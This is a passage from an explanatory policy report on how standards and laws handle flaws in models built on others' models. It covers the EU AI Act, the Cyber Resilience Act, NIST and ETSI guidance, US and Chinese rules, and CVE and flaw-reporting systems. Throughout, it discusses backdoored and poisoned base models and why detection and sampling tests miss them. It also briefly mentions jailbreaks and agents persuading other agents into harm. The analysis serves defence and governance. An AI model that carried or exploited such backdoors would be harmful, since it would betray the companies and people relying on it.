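ISO/IEC 27090, still a draft in 2025, is closer to the subject because it covers security threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data. It gives guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified against it.

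The US standards institute NIST has four relevant projects, all voluntary for private companies. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in March 2025, gives attacks shared names and describes known defences. It is a reference work and contains no requirements.

NIST's secure development profile for generative AI (SP 800-218A, July 2024) gives the most specific guidance of these documents on using other people's models. It recommends that developers verify an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content, and check training data for signs of poisoning and bias. The claims company needs to do almost exactly this, but the profile gives no method for finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

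The other two projects are less mature. NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, in December 2025. The control overlays, which NIST proposed in August 2025, adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to uses such as fine-tuning a model or running an agent. The overlays may eventually have more practical effect than the rest, because US federal agencies already have to use that catalogue.

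RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from the same catalogue, to protect a laboratory's weights from criminals and dishonest employees. These controls could make tampering harder, but a protected model can still have every flaw it picked up in training.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. The high-risk list includes tools for screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. The claims company probably has none of these duties, because handling car-insurance claims isn't on the list, but a company that builds a CV-screening tool on the same base model will have all of them.

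Article 15 is the only one of these duties that explicitly mentions tampered models. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a provider's security measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". A backdoored base model fits that description well.

The Act doesn't say when such measures are appropriate or how well they must work. A provider might argue that scanning was enough, while a regulator might expect the provider to compare the model with its base as well. Neither method can rule out a backdoor, so no reasonable reading of Article 15 requires proof that a model has none.

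Article 15 of the EU AI Act also covers, at least in part, flaws that nobody planted. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and its list of security problems includes "model flaws". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can change because of an attack or for ordinary reasons, and that the cause may lie in the model, its inputs or its training data.

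### What suppliers owe to a high-risk provider

The company with the CV-screening tool needs information from the developers of its base model. Article 25 of the AI Act is meant to ensure that the company gets it, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened that article when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies the provider with an AI model, tool or component for it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the supplied items covered and made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

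The Act exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model (roughly what researchers call a foundation model). So a laboratory can't avoid the agreement just by publishing its model's weights. It is hard to see how this would work in practice, because thousands of companies may download the same model without the laboratory knowing who they are, and a high-risk provider can't force a laboratory in another country to sign anything.

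The hobbyist's position is even less clear. His insurance fine-tune might still be a general-purpose model, since it can write poems as well as answer questions about excess payments, or it might be an ordinary component and therefore exempt. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real value chains as "often far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

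Article 25 also makes a business the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*). Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

This could be a useful way to learn about inherited flaws, but it applies only to whole AI systems, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that supplies only a model. The original provider also has no obligation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which may take only one sentence in the terms of use.

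### What makers of general-purpose models owe

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to issue fines for breaches since August 2026. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* uses computing power to decide which models count. A model that can generate language is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, though the Commission is reviewing this threshold. A common estimate of the training computation is

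$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. If the base model behind the claims assistant has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. That makes it general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build on it. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the type of training data, where it came from and how the maker selected it.

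The same article requires a more detailed file that regulators can request. It must cover methods for detecting biases in the data, where applicable. The minimum list for downstream developers doesn't mention bias, so the company building the product may get less information about it than regulators do. The maker can also withhold trade secrets.

The maker doesn't have to produce either file if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence has to allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, so some open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. Models with systemic risk never qualify. Downstream developers can't work out a model's training history from its published weights, although the exemption presumably exists because openness was thought to make documentation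 less necessary.

An exempt laboratory must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. In the Commission's template, the laboratory lists the main datasets and the largest websites it collected text from. A reader could learn from the summary that a model was trained mostly on English text, but not that its data included 250 poisoned pages.

The people between the laboratory and the company are unlikely to owe any documentation either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't automatically take on a model provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the example model, a third is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. If the hobbyist's 50,000 examples average 500 tokens each and he trains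 on them three times, he uses about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$, less than a sixty-thousandth of that, and merging or compressing a model takes no training.

If the laboratory used an open-source licence, nobody who developed the models behind the claims assistant has to give the company documentation under Article 53, whereas the provider of a closed model would have to supply it if the company had bought access to one.

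A company that doesn't get the documentation it is owed can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The company has to identify itself, show that it builds on the model and give reasons and evidence. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on, although the Commission promises to keep complaints confidential.

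*Article 55* of the Act places further duties on makers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The testing requirement is the Act's strictest for models, but its purpose is to find dangers to society at large, so a tendency to misjudge claims written in one dialect could easily fall outside it. The Act also doesn't require makers to send the incident reports to companies that built products on their models.

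### Permission to look for bias

Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to examine their datasets for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. A company that downloads a base model can do this with its own fine-tuning data but not with pre-training data it has never seen.

Discrimination law already applies to many decisions by insurers and employers, whichever model they use. It makes them responsible for unequal outcomes but doesn't specify how to test a model.

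Testing for bias often requires sensitive information, such as a customer's ethnic origin or health, which EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process. Previously, only providers of high-risk AI systems could use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which extends this exception to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of other AI systems and models, if using the data is strictly necessary. The insurer could therefore use this exception to test the claims assistant for bias, even though the assistant probably isn't high-risk.

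The insurer may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. It also can't pass the data to anyone else, so it could tell the claims company the overall results of a test but couldn't send a list of claimants with their ethnic origins.

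For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a only grants permission, and its text states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

### The postponement and the missing standards

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as CV screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The same delays apply to Articles 15 and 25. The European Union said it postponed the duties mainly because the standards and guidance weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

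The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15.

This rule could discourage repairs. If the company learned in 2028 that its base model had a serious flaw, replacing the model might count as a significant change and trigger all the duties. Keeping the flawed model wouldn't trigger them, though other laws might still require the company to act.

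The AI Act still lacks harmonised standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards, and their drafts include prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18283 on bias. Until the EU cites finished versions, a company has to work out what Article 15 means by appropriate measures and then convince a regulator that its interpretation is right.

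Following EN 304 223 doesn't give a company the same legal presumption as following the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI describes the CEN and CENELEC experts as responsible for those standards. It says EN 304 223 can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and has published a comparison of the two.

Makers of general-purpose models also have no harmonised standard to follow yet. Until one exists, they can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. Otherwise, they can persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

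### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU, whether or not the product uses AI. It would cover the phone version of the claims assistant, but generally not a service that customers reach only through a website.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their product that someone is actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of finding out and more detail within 72 hours, and they must inform affected users. The company would have to report a backdoor in the phone assistant if criminals were using it to approve false claims, but not if nobody was using it.

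The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take due care when they use other people's components, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials covering at least the components they use directly. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it, though a hobbyist maintainer might not reply. Almost no other EU law requires companies to pass information up the supply chain.

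Legislators wrote these rules with program code in mind. It isn't clear that a file of weights counts as a software component, or that a bill of materials limited to direct components would list anything beyond the compressed copy the company downloaded. Bias in a model also counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it.

The 2026 amendment confirms that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its manufacturer has formally declared this. This saves companies from proving the same thing twice. But Article 15 is the only EU rule that mentions poisoned pre-trained components, and it could get less attention if companies satisfy it through a law designed for ordinary software.

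### The United States

US federal policy in 2026 has relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a frontier model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

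The order also prohibits a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for AI models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Government testers might find a serious weakness in a new model before other companies build on it, but the order gives them no power to block its release. The framework applies to frontier models, so it wouldn't cover the hobbyist's fine-tune.

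The order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to identify and fix software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The clearinghouse could help with flaws discovered later, but it is better suited to faulty code than to flaws that a model's derivatives have already inherited.

Federal purchasing rules loosened in the same year. Agencies used to have to get software suppliers to state that they followed secure development practices. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget withdrew that requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for based on risk. An agency can still demand a bill of materials, and it can base that demand on the G7's voluntary list of minimum elements for AI.

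Some sectors have binding rules. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a bill of materials with each application to sell one, listing its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The agency may refuse to consider an application if the list is inadequate. As with the Cyber Resilience Act, it is uncertain how much of a model's lineage the list must cover.

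The Commerce Department dropped a filing requirement from its rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis, the department first planned to make manufacturers and importers file a bill of materials each year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, in effect since March 2025, only requires manufacturers and importers to certify that they have checked their supply chain and to keep documents that prove it.

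Illinois will require audits of AI developers, but only from 2028. Nobody knows yet whether those audits will cover flaws that derivative models inherit.

### China

China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require these companies to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and to take steps against discrimination.

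TC260-003, a more detailed technical document from 2024, told companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one its maker had registered with the authorities. This gives the authorities a record of the base model. Western rules don't require such a record. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it shows companies what the authorities expect of a service.

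TC260-003 is unusual in setting numerical tests. Reviewers must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Suppose the hobbyist's 50,000 examples include 100 poisoned ones. A sample of 4,000 would contain about eight of them:

$$4{,}000 \times \frac{100}{50{,}000} = 8$$

Even if the reviewers recognised all eight, 99.8% of the sample would be acceptable and the dataset would pass. With 250 poisoned pages in a billion, the sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. The test is designed to limit illegal and harmful content and does little to detect backdoors.

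The document also requires companies to test a model's answers for discrimination based on ethnicity, religion, sex, age and other characteristics. These tests can catch a model that writes insulting things about a group, but not necessarily one that rejects more of the group's valid claims.

### Coverage of the five demands

A company that builds on someone else's model would want the rules to establish where the model came from, whether anyone has altered the file, whether the model contains planted behaviour, whether it is biased, and who will warn the company about flaws found later. The table leaves out the Illinois audits and documents that are still drafts or only give guidance.

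| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Origin | Integrity | Planted behaviour | Bias | Notice of later flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Record sources of public training data | Publish hashes | Re-run evaluations, with no test specified | Nothing | Developers notify operators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Record where data came from | No specific check | No specific check | Assess effects on people | Plan for telling users about incidents |
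| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary | Verify before use | Verify before use | Scan and test, with no proven method | Check training data | Process for handling vulnerabilities |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Agreement with suppliers | Measures against tampering, "where appropriate" | Measures against model poisoning, "where appropriate" | Examine and correct datasets | Depends on the agreement with suppliers |
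| AI Act, Article 53 | In force, with many open models exempt | Type and provenance of training data | Nothing | Nothing | Detection methods, for regulators only | Keep documentation up to date |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force for the largest models | Nothing beyond Article 53 | Protect the model from attack | Adversarial testing for systemic risks | Only if it poses a systemic risk | Report serious incidents to authorities |
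| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force, the rest from December 2027 | Bill of materials for direct components | Due care with components | Due care with components | Nothing | Report exploited vulnerabilities and inform users |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Nothing | Nothing | Possible testing before release | Nothing | Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
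| US medical device law | In force | Bill of materials for software | No specific check of models | Nothing specific | Nothing | Plan for handling vulnerabilities |
| China's measures and standards | Measures binding, standard recommended | Lawful source, and a registered base model under the 2024 document | Nothing specific | Sampling of training data | Test answers for discrimination | Nothing specific for downstream developers |

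## Why is there no comprehensive security standard?

The main reason is technical. Nobody can write a complete description of how a general-purpose model should behave, so nobody can test a model against one. The industry also lacks simpler things, such as an agreed way to report a flaw in a model and warn everyone who built on it, but the reasons for that have more to do with money, law and organisation.

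A company could meet every requirement in EN 304 223, which ETSI describes as the first global standard for AI security, and still use a model with a backdoor, because the requirements are about what developers and operators do. ETSI has published a guide that applies them to specific cases, such as a hospital chatbot and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential casework.

A comprehensive standard would add a pass-or-fail test of the model itself, which no current standard offers. The claims company could then look up its base model's hash, see that the model had passed tests for backdoors, bias and other inherited flaws, and rely on the result.

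### No full description of correct behaviour

In traditional engineering, testers check a product against fixed requirements. For example, a car's brakes must stop it within a certain distance, which testers can measure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the case for a product's safety then stays much the same until the design changes or the certificate comes up for renewal.

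It gives several reasons why this doesn't work for AI. Testers often have no settled right answer to compare a model's output with. Models can have abilities that nobody specified, and an outside supplier may update a model after the product has passed its tests. A company that runs downloaded weights avoids the last problem but not the other two. The claims company can require that its assistant never send records to a stranger, but it can't write a rule that decides every ambiguous claim correctly, because experienced claims handlers disagree about some of them.

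A mathematical proof would be stronger than any test, but someone would first have to decide what to prove. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates formal certification as strong in principle but weak in practicality, and identifies no formal property that would fully establish that a model is trustworthy.

A regulator could instead limit how often a system causes harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) accepts that testers can miss serious failures, but suggests that society could set a limit on how many harmful events of each size may happen in a year. If $N(h)$ is the expected number of events a year that cause at least $h$ amount of harm, and $L(h)$ is the limit, the requirement is

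$$N(h) \le L(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

Suppose the insurer processes a million claims a year and will accept one serious data leak every ten years, or one per 10 million claims. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it would need to process about 30 million test claims without a leak. Such limits could work for biases and ordinary mistakes, which happen often enough to measure, but not for backdoors, because the test claims wouldn't contain the trigger.

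Standards committees also tend to write down what good engineers already do, and there is little established practice for fixing models. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million discussions about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub. They used a classifier to identify 312,868 that seemed to be about security, then read a sample of 753 and recorded the problems and solutions that developers described.

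| Subject | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

Most of the solutions for models worked around the flaw, for example by rewording the prompt or filtering the output. Researchers have proposed methods that change the model itself, such as adversarial training, but Nguyen and colleagues found that these had not yet become practical tools for developers.

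The ratios are only rough. The researchers defined security broadly, and the most common type of problem, with 325 cases, was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability. A solution from one category can fix a problem in another. In one discussion, developers made the surrounding program check its inputs more carefully to protect a model from images altered to fool it. Still, a committee that wanted to require proven fixes for flawed models or data would find few.

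### Who pays to find a flaw

Suppose it would cost a laboratory €200,000 to find and document a flaw that would otherwise cost 1,000 downstream companies €5,000 each. The work would save those companies €5 million. But if the laboratory gives its model away, it receives none of that money, and it may get bad publicity for announcing the flaw. A laboratory that considered only its own finances wouldn't do the work.

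Some evidence suggests that developers respond to these incentives. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that several workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities attracted more attention than ordinary software vulnerabilities, which gave companies a strong reason not to disclose them. It adds that some organisations may prefer not to learn about weaknesses in their own systems.

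*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The paper suggests that many of these companies are young and put growth before security, so the missing channels may reflect inexperience as well as a wish to avoid bad news.

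Software companies once had similar reasons to keep quiet, but many now pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues cite research that this often costs less than finding them internally. A government or a large customer could also make testing a condition of sale. The costs explain why laboratories don't volunteer for a demanding test, but they don't explain why nobody requires one.

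Trade secrecy is a good explanation for poor documentation, since laboratories guard their training data closely. It explains the lack of a test less well, because an independent tester could examine the finished weights without seeing the data, or inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement.

### Licences and liability

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no promise that the model is safe. Apache 2.0, a common licence for such models, provides the work "as is" and excludes most liability. If the model has a serious flaw, the company probably can't recover its losses from the laboratory that developed it. The EU's AI Act also places its heaviest duties on whoever sells the finished high-risk system. The laboratory therefore has little legal reason to get its model certified, and users can do little to make it.

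But a licence binds only the people who accept it, and legislators can override it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and bars manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive still leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. Someone who lost family photographs because of a backdoored phone app might be entitled to compensation, but a customer whose valid insurance claim the assistant rejected because of their dialect would have to rely on other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

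### Many committees and slow drafts

Several organisations are writing AI security standards at once. ETSI lists CEN and CENELEC, the International Telecommunication Union and two ISO/IEC committees among those it worked with on EN 304 223. That standard took 20 months to go from the UK code it was based on to the deadline for national adoption, and the leading laboratories replaced their best models several times in that time.

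Even a narrow question can take a long time to settle. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software vulnerabilities, has a working group on AI. The CVE Program (2024) reported in December 2024 that the group was preparing a survey on which AI problems should qualify for a number. In January 2025, the group was still drafting a position paper (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, January 2025). By October, it had a draft playbook and was asking for comments (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, October 2025).

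Some of this delay is avoidable. A standard could specify how to run a test and what counts as failure, and let testing laboratories add new attacks as researchers discover them. Organisations working in parallel would also waste less effort if they compared their results. ETSI has mapped its requirements to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines, so a company can see where the three overlap. But a single, faster committee still wouldn't know how to prove that a model has no backdoor.

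### Should a flawed model get a CVE number?

When a researcher reports a vulnerability in a software library, the CVE Program or one of its partners can give it a number. Companies then search their systems for that number, and everyone can use it to refer to the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* found only one CVE entry about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model as of September 2022. It described a way to copy a spam filter's model and use the copy to get past the filter.

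NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely get numbers. It compares them with a database that answers every query correctly, including ones from an attacker. The fault is in the application that let the attacker query the database. In the same way, a model that misreads an altered photograph is working as its training made it work, and the application should have controlled what reached it. NVIDIA would ask two questions before assigning a number:

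- Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA says the answer to both questions is almost always no, because all models are vulnerable to the same broad types of attack. It names one possible exception: weights that someone has poisoned to plant a backdoor.

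This argument works well for general weaknesses but less well for specific flaws that nobody planted. A number that meant only "this model can be fooled" would apply to every model and help nobody. But when CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code if a request mentioned Tibet, the finding concerned a particular set of weights, and developers who built on them would want to know. They may not be able to repair the weights, but they could check the code more carefully or choose another model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also notes that attacks on AI can target the data and algorithms that determine how a model behaves, rather than program code. An application developer can reduce the damage from such attacks but can't always remove the cause.

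The CVE Program hasn't ruled out assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. Its *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) describes the assignment rules as technology-neutral and the approach to AI as open. However, the program's working group says most problems arise in applications rather than in models. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in its own software, but not to model behaviour such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It asks people to report such behaviour separately.

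Cybersecurity Dive reports that the CVE Program has since given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software made by others. There is still no settled way to assign identifiers to flaws in the models themselves.

The CVE system is particularly ill-suited to bias, because it covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposes a broader category, the flaw, for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and design. This would include an assistant's unfair treatment of dialect speakers when nobody is attacking it.

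Only 320 of the security discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected, or about 0.1%, were linked to a CVE number. This suggests that a company that watched only the CVE list would miss much of what developers report. The 0.1% is not the share of vulnerabilities with a CVE number, because many discussions concerned ordinary faults and several could be about the same vulnerability.

### Warning the people who built on a model

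Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in the summarising model that the hobbyist merged into his own. The researcher would need to contact the hub, the model's maker, the hobbyist, the repackager and the claims company, but may know of only the first two.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Most asked only for a model's name, although developers also need to know the version and how the person was using it. Eight of the systems passed reports to other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind vulnerability reporting for software.

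Vendors may not welcome reports about model behaviour either. Piao and colleagues found that 90% of the disclosure policies that address AI accept reports about copying a model through its answers, compared with only 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Yet most of the public incidents they linked to these vendors concerned model output.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would tag flaw reports and pass them on automatically. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". FLARE-AI puts a similar idea into practice. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and the system can send the report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker.

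This would save the researcher a lot of work, but the flaw report wouldn't automatically reach the claims company. FLARE-AI picks recipients from the name of the affected model, and Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. With a subscription system, the company could follow the tags of every model in its assistant's lineage, but only if it knew which models those were.

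Recalling a model is harder than sending a warning. A laboratory can delete its files from a hub but not the copies that other people have made, some of which are inside other products. In a separate study of models with security warnings, Nguyen and colleagues found one flagged sentiment classifier in five projects that publish container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Deleting the classifier's page wouldn't change the images that users had already downloaded, and it wouldn't affect the models that developers had fine-tuned from the classifier. Those fine-tuned models had 11,925 downloads in total.

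The same problem arises when the flaw is in a dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Ranjan Pal, Alok Kumar Rai and Bodhibrata Nag write in Business Today that nobody could automate the recommended withdrawal of affected models, because no software connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

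Makers of ordinary software haven't fully solved this problem. At a forum organised by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to match a vulnerability in a component with the products that contain that component. Software companies manage with imperfect records, so the makers of AI products can start with imperfect ones too, but they need a common list of known flaws to compare them with.

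### The case against certifying models

Some researchers think certifying a model separately from its product would be a mistake. The claims assistant could leak records even with a harmless model if someone gave it too much access to the insurer's database. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and human oversight around it. It proposes that evaluators assess the model and these surrounding parts together.

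Pal, Rai and Nag describe a hypothetical system that flags suspicious lung scans in 200 hospitals. One small configuration file sets how suspicious a scan must look before the system flags it. If someone sets the threshold too high, the system misses cancers, even though the model's weights haven't changed. With about 2,000 scans a year at each hospital, the mistake could affect 400,000 patients. A certificate for the model would remain accurate and might make the hospitals less likely to check the threshold.

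Other AI systems can also change a model's behaviour. *Emergence World* (2026) tested groups of agents and argues that a model certified as safe on its own may behave unsafely among agents built on other companies' models. Those agents could persuade it to do something harmful or give it incentives that no tester had considered. The paper recommends testing models in realistic groups and limiting what the agents can do.

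These objections are strong against a certificate that simply calls a model "safe", but weaker against one that names the exact file, the tests and the results. If thousands of companies build on the same base model, it makes sense for one well-equipped laboratory to test it for known backdoors and publish what it finds. Each company would still have to test its own product, but could focus on what it had changed.

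A product test also can't fully replace a model test. If the assistant leaks a record, a test of the whole product may not show whether the model, the adapter or the database permissions caused the leak. And if the company fixes the leak with a filter, another company using the same model may have the same problem.

### How software bills of materials became a requirement

Ordinary software has no comprehensive security standard either. No general law requires a company to prove that its program has no vulnerabilities, because nobody could prove that for a large program. Governments have instead required narrower things that a supplier can provide, such as a bill of materials.

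Software developers had formats for listing components years before governments asked for the lists. The SolarWinds attack then reached US government agencies through a trusted supplier's update. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order requiring officials to write guidance on software security, including how to give buyers a list of components, called a bill of materials. Two months later, the Commerce Department published the minimum elements such a bill should contain. Binding requirements followed for medical devices and in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

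Progress hasn't been steady. A rule that depends on government purchasing can disappear when the government changes its policy. In 2026, for example, the White House reversed its decision to make software suppliers vouch for their development practices.

With the G7's minimum elements for AI, AI bills of materials are roughly where software bills of materials were in July 2021. Formats exist and governments have agreed on what one should contain, but few buyers require one. A large customer could change that before backdoor detection is solved, since suppliers can already state a model's hash and its known parent models.

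However, a company that receives a list of AI models still has no catalogue of known flaws in their weights to check it against. For software, the CVE list of known vulnerabilities was already more than 20 years old when the 2021 order appeared, so companies could compare a list of components with it.
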